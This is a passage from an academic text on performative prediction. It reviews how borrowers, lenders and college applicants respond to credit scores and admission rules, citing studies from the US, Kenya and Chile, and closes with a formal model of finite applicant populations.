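Some newer products let borrowers openly add information to their credit files. Experian Boost, which the credit bureau Experian introduced in 2019, lets people connect a bank account so that their on-time payments for phones, utilities and similar bills count in their Experian file. The payments are real, so they give lenders accurate information. But borrowers decide whether to add them, and the service leaves out late payments. People who paid their bills on time have the most to gain, so the added records describe a selected group.

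Suppose two borrowers have the same short credit history, and one uses a service that adds two years of phone payments to it. A lender can reasonably judge that borrower a better risk. Whether it should also judge the other a worse risk depends on why they added nothing. They might have missed a payment, dislike sharing bank data or never have heard of the service. As more people use the service, those who still add nothing will increasingly be people with missed payments. A formula fitted when few people used it would then misestimate their risk, even if nobody's payment habits had changed.

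Two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, use trended data, meaning a borrower's balances over about two years. The older scores that mortgage lenders have relied on mostly use the latest reported balance. The Federal Housing Finance Agency approved both newer scores in 2022. It oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages, and in July 2025 it said lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies.

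Trended data mainly changes how long a borrower must keep balances low to raise a score. A borrower who has used 80 percent of a card's limit for two years can pay off the balance a month before applying for a mortgage. Under a score based on the latest balance, the record then looks like that of someone who never borrows much. Under a score that uses trended data, the earlier months still count, so the borrower would have to keep the balance low for much longer. That takes more effort and is more likely to reflect a real improvement in the borrower's finances. This is an inference from how the scores work. Measuring the response would require comparing borrowers' balances before and after lenders adopt scores that use trended data.

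### Default models that failed when lenders changed

Lenders, like borrowers, can respond to a scoring model. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors instead of keeping them. On average, lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans in the years up to 2000 and about 70 percent afterwards.

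The explanation depends on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, can be written down and passed to an investor. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking questions, for example that a borrower's job is about to end or that an appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Collecting soft information costs money, and investors won't pay for it because they can't verify it. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore has little reason to collect it.

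In a hypothetical example, 100 people with a credit score of 600 apply for a mortgage. Careful questions would reveal 20 of them to be bad risks, half of whom would default, while 5 percent of the other 80 would. A lender that keeps its loans asks the questions and lends only to the 80, of whom 4 default (5 percent). A lender that sells its loans approves everyone, and 14 default (14 percent). The applicants and their scores are the same in both cases, so a default model fitted to the first lender's loans will badly underestimate defaults among the second's.

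Two findings suggest that lenders did change in this way. In 1997, borrowers' credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in their interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost half. Interest rates among borrowers with the same score also converged, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones. Soft information should matter most for borrowers with low scores, so their rates would converge fastest if lenders stopped using it.

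Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The shortfall was 14.7 points for loans made in 2005 and 25.5 points for those made in 2006. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the 2005 and 2006 errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little documentation, as expected under the explanation.

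House prices began to fall during the later years, and falling prices also cause defaults. When the researchers refitted the model each year and accounted for house price changes in each state, about half of the error remained. They also fitted a model to the earliest loans with little documentation and used it to predict defaults among similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors rose sharply. Its average error was close to zero.

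In these data, the lender has the applicant's role in the game between Jury and Contestant. Investors judged loans by a few recorded features, and lenders supplied loans that looked good on those features. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) say that lenders had an incentive to do this even if other facts pointed to a worse borrower. The study clearly shows that prediction got worse, but the lenders' response is an inference from the pattern of interest rates and errors, since soft information by definition leaves no record that researchers could check.

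Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, dispute how widely this explanation applies. They used millions of US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, from across the credit spectrum. Models fitted to one period often predicted defaults in another very inaccurately, and machine learning methods also failed. The failures continued after 2008, when the kind of loan sales that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost stopped.

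Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to a changing economy. A loan that is large relative to the house's value is much riskier if prices then fall than if they rise, so loans with the same recorded features default at different rates in different years. Fitting on loans from both good and bad times generally made the standard statistical model more stable but did little for the machine learning method they tested.

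Their result shows that default models can fail without the change in lenders' incentives, though it doesn't show that incentives played no part before 2007. Together, the two papers imply that a lender can't easily tell why its predictions are getting worse, because gaming by borrowers, carelessness by loan officers and a fall in house prices can all produce more defaults than the score implies. Only the first two are responses to how the score is used.

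### Interest rates as a cause of default

The interest rate is the standard example of outcome performativity. Rajan and colleagues included the rate in their default model and found that borrowers who paid higher rates were more likely to default, even when their scores and loan-to-value ratios were the same. This doesn't show how many defaults the rates caused, because lenders in the late 1990s knew things about borrowers that aren't in the data and charged more to those they considered riskier. Those borrowers would have defaulted more often even if they had paid the same rates as everyone else.

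To isolate the effect of the rate itself, a researcher needs borrowers whose rates differ for reasons unrelated to their risk. A lender could offer randomly chosen rates to people it has already approved, or a researcher could follow borrowers whose contracts fixed the date of a rate change years in advance. In the loan example used to illustrate performative prediction, ε stood for this effect, and its value of 0.1 was an assumption. A regression like the one in the mortgage study can't be used to estimate its true value.

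The mortgage data show that what an interest rate indicates about a borrower depends on how lenders set it. In 1997 a low rate was a sign that a loan officer had looked at the borrower and been satisfied. By 2006 it mostly duplicated the information in the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. A model trained on the earlier loans would have given low rates too much weight when applied to the later ones, which may account for part of the errors.

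### How Kenyan lenders deal with gaming

Lenders rarely describe how they handle borrowers who try to influence a score. For *Risk, Data, Alignment*, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) spent nine months in 2025 among the people who build credit scores in Nairobi. They observed four start-ups, attended industry events and interviewed 32 people from banks, telephone companies, start-ups and government. They recorded what lenders believe borrowers do but did not measure borrowers' responses.

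Much of the concern is about loan limits. A start-up that the researchers call Moonshot sets each borrower's limit according to risk, starting riskier people with less and raising their limits if they behave well. A borrower can repay a series of small loans to qualify for a large one and then keep the money. One of Moonshot's developers called such attempts to reach higher limits an "adversarial problem". Because the early repayments are real, past repayment alone doesn't distinguish this borrower from an honest one who is building a record.

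A data scientist at a large bank described a simpler form of gaming. Customers had worked out that their limits rose when they kept money in their accounts and used them often, which made the bank's own transaction data easy to manipulate. The bank still uses this data but has reduced its influence, as FICO did with authorised users. Credit bureau data now makes up 85 percent of the final score, and the bank's internal score makes up 15 percent. The bank also caps how far account activity can raise a limit and checks what the customer can afford. Someone who could afford to repay 1,500 shillings might get a loan of 1,000.

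Björkegren and colleagues mention a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts was to raise the amount they could borrow. A person who saves more to get a bigger loan may also become better able to repay it, so part of what the bank regards as manipulation could be improvement.

Measures against gaming can flag people who aren't gaming. Moonshot treats a phone as suspicious if, for example, someone has used it for 20 loan applications in ten days under four different numbers. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that sharing a phone is common in rural areas and among poorer people in cities, whom these lenders say they want to reach. Borrowers also change SIM cards to escape debts, and phone companies reissue unused numbers, so a new owner can inherit a stranger's bad record.

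Some lenders respond to changing data by retraining. One large bank refits its models of existing customers every month. Moonshot, which has at least 15 models, updates them less regularly and relies more on its assumptions about borrowers' psychology. The lenders attribute the decay of their models to shifts in behaviour, but a model can also be wrong from the start. Moonshot's first model for new applicants relied mainly on how much money had passed through their accounts in the previous six months. Only about 20 percent of the borrowers it approved repaid, although they hadn't gamed the model. The developers concluded that people with a large cash flow often had several loans at once and didn't much mind the small penalties for paying late.

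The Hustler Fund, a digital lending scheme that the Kenyan government launched in November 2022, shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of default. The president announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, so borrowers knew they would not face one of the usual penalties. A manager who had worked at a large telephone company told the researchers that repayment was well below 40 percent, compared with about 60 percent for mobile loans generally. But the fund also lent to people whom other lenders had turned away, and it ignored information that those lenders used, such as sports betting and account turnover. Any of these choices could have raised defaults, but only the first required borrowers to change their behavior in response.

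## College admission rules in operation

Admission rules can be easier to study than lending rules, because governments sometimes change an admission rule on a known date and keep records of every pupil. Texas and Chile both published rules that compare pupils with others from their own high school. This gives pupils a reason to change schools, and studies have estimated how many did. Researchers know much less about how applicants respond to rules that colleges publish only in part, and almost nothing about how applicants respond to algorithms they never see.

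### Choosing a high school in Texas

Texas adopted its class-rank law after a 1996 court ruling led to a ban on considering race in admission to its public universities. Between 1995 and 1997, Black, Hispanic and Native American students fell from 20 to 16 percent of enrolment at the University of Texas at Austin and from 20 to 13 percent at Texas A&M, the state's other flagship university. From 1998, the law guaranteed a place to students in the top 10 percent of their high school class.

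*Jockeying for position* (Cullen, Long and Reback, 2013) examines whether pupils responded to the law by choosing high schools with weaker classmates. If a pupil has a chance τ of reaching the top 10 percent at a school and a chance a of getting into a flagship through ordinary admission, the law raises the chance of admission by τ(1 − a). For a pupil whose ordinary chance is 70 percent, the guarantee adds 6 percentage points at a school where the pupil has a 20 percent chance of reaching the top 10 percent, and 18 points at a school where that chance is 60 percent.

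Few pupils could gain much by switching high schools. The two flagships had already been admitting nearly every applicant in the top 10 percent, turning away only about 225 a year between 1992 and 1997. Pupils outside the top 40 percent on the state's eighth-grade tests almost never applied to a flagship. Others had no alternative high school nearby where they would rank much higher. Transferring late seldom helped, because high schools usually made newcomers wait before they could count towards the top 10 percent. Cullen and colleagues therefore studied the move from middle school to high school, when most pupils change schools anyway.

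The researchers used state test records to follow six cohorts of eighth graders, from 1992–93 to 1997–98. The first three cohorts had chosen a high school before the law existed. For each high school, the researchers calculated the statewide percentile a pupil needed to reach the top 10 percent there. These thresholds averaged the 88th percentile and ranged from the 56th to the 99th. The researchers held each school's threshold at its value for the first cohort, because test scores were becoming more alike across districts for reasons unrelated to the law.

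After the law, strong pupils who could choose between high schools with very different thresholds moved towards those with lower thresholds. Similar pupils without such a choice showed little change. The average shift was small. Among pupils in the top tenth of the state whose middle school fed several high schools, the threshold at the chosen school fell by 0.43 percentile points.

A small average could mean that many pupils moved a little or that a few moved a long way. To find out which, the researchers fitted a model of school choice in the 65 districts with more than one high school. They estimated that 1.1 percent of the pupils who had a real choice went to a different school because of the law. Among those likely to apply to a flagship, the share was 5.2 percent, or just over 140 pupils in each cohort. These pupils chose schools with thresholds 19 percentile points lower. The records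 show the shift in enrolment, but the figure of 140 comes from comparing the model's predictions with and without the law, so nobody can say which pupils they were.

A 2011 draft by Cullen and colleagues reported that as many as 25 percent of pupils with a motive and an opportunity to change schools had done so. The later text still gives a figure of about a quarter, but there it is the ratio of pupils who changed schools to pupils who would have applied to a flagship and been turned down. Pupils can't know when choosing a high school whether a flagship would turn them down, so the researchers warn against reading the ratio as a response rate.

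Most of these pupils responded by staying with their middle school classmates and going to the neighbourhood high school instead of a magnet school, a more competitive school that draws pupils from a wider area. This improves a pupil's rank without any extra learning, but it is a bigger sacrifice than buying books for display, because the pupil spends years in a school with weaker classmates. On average, the poverty rate at the chosen school was 22 percentage points higher.

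The response slightly undermined the law's aim of racial diversity. Black pupils responded at the highest rate, with more than 9 percent of likely Black applicants who had a choice changing schools. But schools with low thresholds tend to have many Black and Hispanic pupils, so these pupils were the ones displaced from the top 10 percent. About a fifth of the white pupils who chose a weaker school took a top 10 percent place from a Black or Hispanic pupil, while Black and Hispanic pupils who did the same displaced, on average, no white pupils. On net, the response raised the white share of the top 10 percent, but only negligibly, because so few pupils moved.

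The estimate covers only the first three cohorts under the law, and the incentive has since grown. At one point UT Austin filled more than 80 percent of its places automatically, leaving few for other applicants. The study also does not capture families who chose a neighbourhood or a middle school with class rank in mind. In a survey of Texas pupils who were in tenth grade in 2002, 10 percent of those who had changed high schools by 2004 said they did so to improve their rank.

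### Last-minute transfers in Chile

Chile provides a clearer test, because pupils learned the formula at a known time and the universities later closed a loophole in it. All of Chile's public universities and some private ones admit students through one central system. Each degree programme scores applicants with its own published weighted sum of their national test score, school grades and, since the 2013 intake, a "relative ranking" score.

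The ranking compares a pupil's average grade with those of the three previous graduating classes at the same school. A pupil below the earlier classes' average gets no bonus. Above that average, the bonus grows with the grade, and anyone who beats the best grade in those three classes gets the maximum score, which was then 850 points. The comparison group has already left, so classmates don't compete with each other for rank as they do in Texas.

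Suppose a pupil has an average of 6.2 on Chile's scale of 1 to 7. At the pupil's own school, earlier classes averaged 5.8 and their best pupil had 6.7, so the pupil gets part of the bonus. At a nearby school, earlier classes averaged 5.3 and their best pupil had 6.1, so the pupil would get all 850 points. At first the formula counted only the school from which a pupil graduated, and Chile lets pupils transfer until two months before the end of the school year.

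The universities introduced the ranking in 2012 but explained its formula to pupils only in November 2013, so the class that began its final year in March 2014 was the first that could plan around it from the start. In *Strategic Responses to College Admission Policies*, Concha-Arriagada (2026) used records of 1.29 million final-year pupils from 2010 to 2018. She calculated the ranking score each pupil would have earned at every high school within two kilometres of their primary school. Just over a third would have gained from moving to a typical school nearby.

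Between 2013 and 2014, the probability of changing schools during the final year rose by 1.2 percentage points more for these pupils than for the others. The whole increase came from Santiago, where it was 2.4 points on a base of 1.7 percent. The extra transfers came towards the end of the school year, when moving is easiest for pupils, with no increase at the start. In Santiago, the two groups showed no such difference before 2014 or from 2015 onwards.

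It vanished because the universities changed the rule. Diario UACh's *Consejo de Rectores ratifica que no habrá cambios al Ranking este año* reported that the rectors' council would keep the formula for that year's applicants but, from the following year, would count every high school a pupil had attended. The council also worried that pupils at the receiving schools could lose scholarships for good grades when stronger pupils arrived. The new calculation has applied since the 2016 intake, according to *Puntaje Ranking*, a help page from the education ministry (Mineduc).

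The timing makes this the strongest evidence that applicants respond to a published admission rule. The response began once pupils knew the formula, appeared only among those who could gain, and stopped when the rule no longer rewarded it. The study observes the transfers in records rather than inferring them from a model. The response was concentrated in some groups of Santiago pupils who could gain, with transfers rising 8 points in public schools, 4.5 points in high-performing schools and 3.2 points among those whose parents had high educational ambitions for them. Those who transferred moved to schools with lower thresholds, weaker results and poorer pupils. The total number of transfers did not jump, because about 21,000 Chilean pupils change schools around their final year anyway.

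Pupils who moved in the last months of school had little time to learn anything new, so this was gaming. Those who stood to gain in Santiago became 1.4 percentage points more likely to enrol in a highly selective programme and 2.6 points less likely to graduate on time, though no less likely to graduate eventually. Concha-Arriagada scales these figures up to estimate the effect on the pupils who actually transferred, and finds that a transfer lowered the chance of graduating on time by 108 percentage points. That is impossible, so the unscaled figures are a safer guide. Either the scaled estimate is very imprecise or the pupils who stood to gain differed in other ways that year.

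Transfers also affected who got into the most selective universities. Concha-Arriagada reran the central admission procedure for the 2015 intake twice, once with pupils' actual schools and once with every pupil returned to the school where they began the final year. Without transfers, the ranking would have raised the number of students from the least educated families at these universities by 5 percent. With transfers, the increase was 3.5 percent, so transfers reduced the policy's effect by about 30 percent. Admissions to the system as a whole barely changed.

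The 30 percent estimate is less certain than the evidence of transfers. The simulation removes every final-year transfer, including the many that had nothing to do with the ranking, and it assumes that moving doesn't change a pupil's grades or test scores. *Switching for the win*, an earlier account by Concha-Arriagada, put the loss at 90 percent, so the result depends heavily on the method. The ranking's effect was modest even before transfers eroded it. *The Effect of Including High School Grade Rankings* found that the ranking changed few individual admissions, although it made the admitted group more equal by income and gender.

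### Rising grades and a new formula

In *Políticas de inclusión universitaria y comportamiento estratégico en educación secundaria*, González and Johnson (2018) studied grades and school changes after Chile's reform and found signs that both pupils and schools had altered their behaviour. The ranking rewards both harder work and more generous marking, as *Increased learning or GPA inflation?* notes.

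A system that compares each class with earlier ones also encourages schools to keep raising grades. Suppose a school raises everyone's grades by 0.3. That year's pupils look better than the three classes before them and get a larger bonus. Their grades then enter the comparison group, so later pupils need the extra 0.3 just to keep up, and the school has to raise grades again to give them an advantage. The share of Chilean pupils finishing school with an average above 6.0 rose from 20 percent in 2011 to 41 percent in 2023, according to *Grade Rankings Agreed to Be Modified*, a report by AACRAO, the US association of college registrars and admissions officers. The committee that oversees admission concluded that the ranking had encouraged grade inflation and no longer separated applicants well. The national figures can't show how much of the rise the ranking caused, because it took effect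 at every school at once.

Chile has responded with a new formula, which applies from the 2028 intake. Under Diario Oficial's *Modifica Resolución N° 5.250 Exenta, de 2022* (2025), the score will depend only on a pupil's position relative to earlier pupils, not on the grade itself. For each of the four years of high school, officials will rank the pupil's grade against the grades of everyone who passed that year level at the same school, in the same type of education, during the three previous years. Each position becomes a score between 458 and 1,000, and the final ranking score is the average of the four.

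The list must contain at least 93 people. If a school has fewer, officials combine it with similar schools in the same municipality, then the province, then the region, until there are enough. The minimum prevents a pupil's score from depending on only a few earlier pupils.

The new formula limits the effect of a final-year transfer to a quarter of the score. It also reduces the advantage of a school that has always marked generously, because a pupil with a 6.5 ranks only in the middle of the list if half of the earlier pupils did better. But a school that starts to mark more generously will still help its current pupils, since the list leaves out their own class. A pupil who ties with earlier pupils gets the best of the tied positions. If 30 of 100 earlier pupils had a perfect 7.0, the next pupil with a 7.0 ranks at the top, so schools still have a reason to give many perfect grades. These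 are inferences from the formula, and nobody can measure the response until pupils have applied under it.

### Retaking and preparing for tests

Most selective US colleges publish no formula, but applicants know that high scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main entrance tests, help. Many colleges say that they "superscore", or combine an applicant's best result on each section from different sittings. Someone who scores 700 in reading and 620 in mathematics, then 650 and 700 on a second try, has a superscore of 1400, although neither sitting produced more than 1350.

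Superscoring rewards extra sittings even if the applicant learns nothing in between. Suppose chance moves each section score up or down with a standard deviation of 30 points. The better of two scores on a section then averages 17 points above the applicant's true level (30 divided by the square root of π). With two sections, the superscore is about 34 points too high after two sittings and about 51 points too high after three. The college could subtract the excess if everyone sat the test equally often, but some applicants sit it more often than others.

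Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020), in *Take Two!*, found that only about half of SAT takers retook the test, and that low-income, Black and Hispanic pupils did so less often. They measured the effect of retaking by comparing pupils who just missed a round-number score, such as 1,000, with those who just reached it, because those who just miss are more likely to try again. Retaking raised scores and made pupils more likely to enrol at a four-year college. The study does not show how many pupils retake because of superscoring. A higher second score can also reflect learning, familiarity with the test or luck.

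Test preparation is also common, but its effect seems smaller than its sellers suggest. Derek Briggs (2009) reviewed the research for the US association of admission counsellors in *Preparation for College Admission Exams* and concluded that coaching adds at most about 30 points to a combined score out of 1,600. The gain may include some real learning, since practice questions can improve a student's algebra.

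Theorists often treat preparation as the standard response to an admission rule. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, for example, assume that applicants to a college with a fixed number of places put effort into their scores after seeing last year's cutoff. As evidence that admission has grown more competitive, they cite a study showing that mathematics scores among students accepted at leading US colleges rose steadily between 1986 and 2003. But scores would also rise if more strong pupils applied to the same few colleges, even if nobody prepared harder.

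### Applicants who withhold their scores

When the Covid-19 pandemic closed test centres in 2020, most US colleges made test scores optional. Withholding a score changes only what the college knows about an applicant, not the applicant's ability or the score itself.

Applicants had to guess whether a score would help them, and many seem to have guessed wrong. At Dartmouth College's request, Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024) reviewed its policy and found hundreds of less advantaged applicants who had withheld scores in the 1400s that would have helped them. Dartmouth's admissions officers judge a score against the applicant's circumstances, so a 1400 is impressive from a school where few pupils reach 1100. These applicants apparently compared themselves with Dartmouth's typical admitted student. In a follow-up paper, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) estimated that high-scoring disadvantaged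 applicants could raise their chance of admission from about 3 percent to about 10 percent by reporting their scores.

Optional score reporting makes the mistake easier to repeat. Colleges usually publish the range of scores among their new students, and under an optional policy that range covers only students who submitted scores. As applicants with middling scores stop submitting them, the published range rises without any change in whom the college admits, and the next year's applicants see a higher standard.

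The Dartmouth evidence covers score disclosure at one very selective college and relies on researchers' estimates of how officers would have treated scores they did not see. Still, it shows that responding to a partly known rule can harm applicants, as it did the people in the Kenyan experiment who guessed wrongly which behaviour the app rewarded.

Many of the most selective colleges have since restored their requirements:

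- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in 2022.
- Dartmouth, Yale, Brown, Harvard, Caltech and the University of Texas at Austin announced their return in 2024. Yale also accepts results from Advanced Placement or International Baccalaureate exams.
- Stanford, Cornell, the University of Pennsylvania and Johns Hopkins required scores again from applicants for entry in 2026.
- Princeton announced in October 2025 that it would do the same for entry in 2028.

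The University of Texas at Austin had a particular reason to require test scores, because class rank is a weak indicator of how well different high schools prepare their students. It reported that students who submitted scores earned first-semester grade averages 0.86 points higher (on a four-point scale) than those who didn't, after controlling for class rank and other factors. Part of that gap could be due to other differences between students who chose to submit scores and those who didn't.

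### Algorithms that applicants do not see

In 2013 the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a program called GRADE to help choose its doctoral students. Waters and Miikkulainen (2014), who built it, trained a logistic regression on the department's past decisions to estimate how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Reviewers then spent most of their time on borderline applicants, and the department cut its total reviewing time by at least 74 percent. The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, amid criticism that a model trained on past decisions could repeat past biases.

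Applicants did not receive their GRADE scores, but the developers had described the system in print, so a determined applicant could have learned roughly what it rewarded. No study has looked at whether applicants responded to it. The evaluation measured how much time the committee spent on review and how far it agreed with the system.

Colleges now use AI more widely in admissions. About half of US admissions offices were already using some kind of AI tool by 2023, according to an industry survey cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes a procedure that Virginia Tech introduced for applicants entering in 2026. One person and an AI system developed by university researchers each score an essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points out of 12. Staff make the final decisions.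 The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew criticism in 2025 after its student newspaper reported that it used AI to assess the grammar and style of essays.

At most, these universities tell applicants that a machine helps score their writing, without explaining how features of the writing affect the score. An applicant might respond by writing in a plainer style, copying successful essays or asking a chatbot to imitate them. No published study has measured whether applicants changed their essays because an AI system would read them.

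In a survey by the education research group foundry10 (2024), about a third of students who had applied to college the previous year said they had used AI for help with an essay, most often for ideas or editing. About 6 percent had relied on it for a final draft. Because chatbots became available to everyone at about the same time, the survey can't separate a response to admission rules from a general change in how teenagers write.

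Essays written by AI could make a model trained on older essays less accurate, because applicants can now produce fluent prose without skill or help from adults. *Large Language Models, Social Demography, and Hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-generated essays with ones that people wrote before chatbots were common, and found that the AI essays most resembled those of male applicants from privileged backgrounds. A scoring model that had learned to associate that style with successful applicants might therefore favor AI-written essays. As a precaution, Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical rating in 2024, although its admissions officers still read them.

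### When officers see a different score

An applicant gains from satisfying a hidden model only if its score affects the decision. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does in a randomised experiment at a highly selective US university. The university had made test scores optional, and its officers faced more applications with less information. It therefore introduced a model that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from grades, courses, essays, activities and other items in the file. Officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10 and used it to decide which files to read early or look at again. The university did not use the score to admit or reject anyone automatically.

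The researchers built two models in the same way, training one on applications from 2020–21 and the other on applications from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. The two were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 regular admission round. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from.

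Among the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, and it was no clearer among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10.

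The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, so an increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that the officers did not simply follow the score, but the score could still have had a moderate influence.

The study also can't show why the effect was small. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Every applicant had a score from one of the two models, so there was no comparison group without scores. A university that used its model to reject the lowest-scoring applicants automatically could see a very different result.

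The experiment tests how officers respond to the scores. Applicants could not have changed their applications in response, because the scores varied only after they had applied. The results suggest that an applicant who found a way to raise this model's score by a step or two would have gained little from the score itself. But the officers read the same essays and transcripts as the model, so a change that raised the score could also have impressed the officers directly.

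## Models of a finite set of applicants

The university that compared two prediction models had 19,545 regular applicants that round and could have listed them all. A bank can likewise list its customers. The standard model of performative prediction instead uses a distribution from which the institution could draw new people without limit.

This simplification leaves out much of what happens in lending and admissions. One person can make a visible difference, as in the Texas class of 40, and the people whose data train the next rule have often already reacted to the last one. For example, the Nairobi bank refits its models of existing customers every month, using data from borrowers who were subject to earlier versions.

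Borrowers also apply more than once, and someone who pays down a card this year carries the lower balance into next year's record. A lender's data therefore depend on its past rules as well as its present one. The distribution map can't represent this because it is stateless, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, meaning that the same rule always produces the same data. A model of lending should instead follow the same people from one rule to the next. A model of admissions can use a new set of applicants each year because most college applicants apply only once.

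### Performative risk for N people

Number the applicants from 1 to N. Let zᵢ(θ) be the data, both features and outcome, that the institution would record for applicant i if it used rule θ. The performative risk of θ is the average loss over the list:

PR(θ) = (1/N) × [ℓ(z₁(θ); θ) + ℓ(z₂(θ); θ) + … + ℓ(z_N(θ); θ)]

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of rule θ on data z. Performatively optimal and performatively stable rules are defined as before, but with averages over the list instead of a distribution.

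A model of N applicants is a special case of the distribution map, in which D(θ) gives each applicant's data a weight of 1/N. Results proved for every distribution map therefore hold for this model, but results that require the data to change gradually with the rule may fail.

The list also identifies whose record is whose, which a distribution leaves out. Suppose a new rule leads one borrower to cut her credit use from 80 percent of her limit to 20 percent, and an equally reliable borrower to raise his from 20 to 80. Both records have changed by 60 percentage points, but the distribution of records is the same, so the earth mover's distance between the old data and the new is zero.

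The institution observes zᵢ(θ) only for the rule it used, and has to estimate or assume its values for other rules. The notation also implies that each applicant's data depend on the rule alone. If places are limited, or if applicants copy their friends, each applicant's data also depend on what others do. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models one such case, in which people play a cooperation game with their neighbours on a network and predictions of each person's behaviour influence their choices.

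Researchers have built several models of a finite set of people but rarely call them by the same name. The formula above is essentially the one in *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) for a fixed set of participants. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) replaces the original distribution with n recorded data points of equal weight. Its theorem on when performative risk has a single, easily found minimum makes no assumption about that distribution, so it also applies to the n points. In that paper, however, the points represent a larger population. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) uses the phrase "finite populations" for applicants and institutions who copy the more successful members of their own group.

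### A fresh sample every round

A finite sample is different from a finite population. In the finite-sample version of retraining, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the lender draws a new set of people from D(θ) in each round, fits the next rule to them and never sees them again. The stable rule is still defined by the whole distribution, which the sample only approximates.

Their theorem gives a sample size that is large enough. Suppose the lender wants to end up within a distance δ of the stable rule, with a probability of at least 1 − p. The loss must meet the same conditions as before, extreme values in the data must be rare, and the sensitivity ε must be below γ/(2β), which is half the limit that applies when the lender sees the whole distribution. It is then enough to draw, in round t, a number of people on the order of

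(1/(εδ))^m × log(t/p)

where m is the dimension of the data, counting the outcome as well as the features.

The proof uses a sample of this size to keep the sampling error, measured in earth mover's distance, below εδ. When the current rule is at a distance d from the stable one, the response shifts the data by at most εd in the same metric. While d is larger than δ, the shift and the sampling error add up to less than 2εd, so refitting multiplies the distance by at most 2εβ/γ, which is below 1. Once the rule is within δ, the next sample can't push it out again, by the same calculation.

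With εδ = 0.1 and m = 10, the formula gives about 10¹⁰ applicants per round, ignoring constants and the logarithm. That is more than the number of people alive. The Kaggle records used in the credit simulations have ten features and an outcome, so m is 11 and the formula gives about 10¹¹ applicants, whereas the first simulator had 18,357 records.

The exponent reflects how the number of points needed to cover a space grows with its dimension. Points 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1 with about ten points, a square with about 100 and a ten-dimensional cube with about 10¹⁰. The proof requires the sample to resemble the whole distribution in this sense, although fitting a rule with a few weights requires much less.

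The theorem therefore greatly overstates the sample size a lender needs. The size it requires even grows as the response gets weaker, because the proof compares the sampling error with the shift that the response causes. If nobody responded, the formula would give an infinite sample size, even though the lender would face an ordinary fitting problem.

### Four applicants and a moving cutoff

When a college has the records of all its applicants, modeling them as a finite population avoids sampling error. But a small change in the college's decision rule can cause an abrupt change in the applicants' data.

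In a simple example, a college has four applicants, whose scores are 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The last two are qualified. Each applicant can add up to 1 point to their score without learning anything, and does so only if that is enough to reach the cutoff. After each round, the college finds out who was qualified and sets the new cutoff halfway between the highest recorded score of an unqualified applicant and the lowest recorded score of a qualified one.

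| Cutoff | Recorded scores after the response | Wrong decisions | Next cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 5.25 |
| 5.25 | 3.5, 5.25, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 5.375 |
| 5.375 | 3.5, 5.375, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 5.4375 |
| 5.5 | 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 5.6 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.6, 6.5 | 0 | 5.05 |

Starting from 5, the cutoff gradually rises towards 5.5 and always admits the unqualified applicant who started at 4.5. Each new cutoff classifies everyone in the latest data correctly, but that applicant then moves up to it, and a quarter of the college's decisions are wrong again. If the cutoff ever reached 5.5, it would stay there, because the two middle applicants would have identical scores and no cutoff could separate them.

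With a cutoff of 5.6, the college makes no mistakes. The unqualified applicant at 4.5 would need 1.1 points and gives up, while the qualified applicant at 5.5 adds 0.1 and gets in. Any cutoff above 5.5 and up to 6.5 works equally well. But if the college uses 5.6 and then refits at the midpoint between the two scores, the cutoff falls to 5.05 and the unqualified applicant gets in again. To keep the better cutoff, the college has to know that applicants can add up to one point, or remember that the higher cutoff worked better.

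The data jump just above 5.5. At exactly 5.5, the second applicant's recorded score is 5.5. At 5.5 + h, for any small h > 0, it is 4.5. The third applicant's score rises by h, so the earth mover's distance between the two sets of scores is (1 + h)/4. The sensitivity condition requires this distance to be at most εh, so ε must be more than 25 when h is 0.01 and more than 250 when h is 0.001. No fixed ε satisfies the condition for every h, so the convergence theorem for retraining does not apply.

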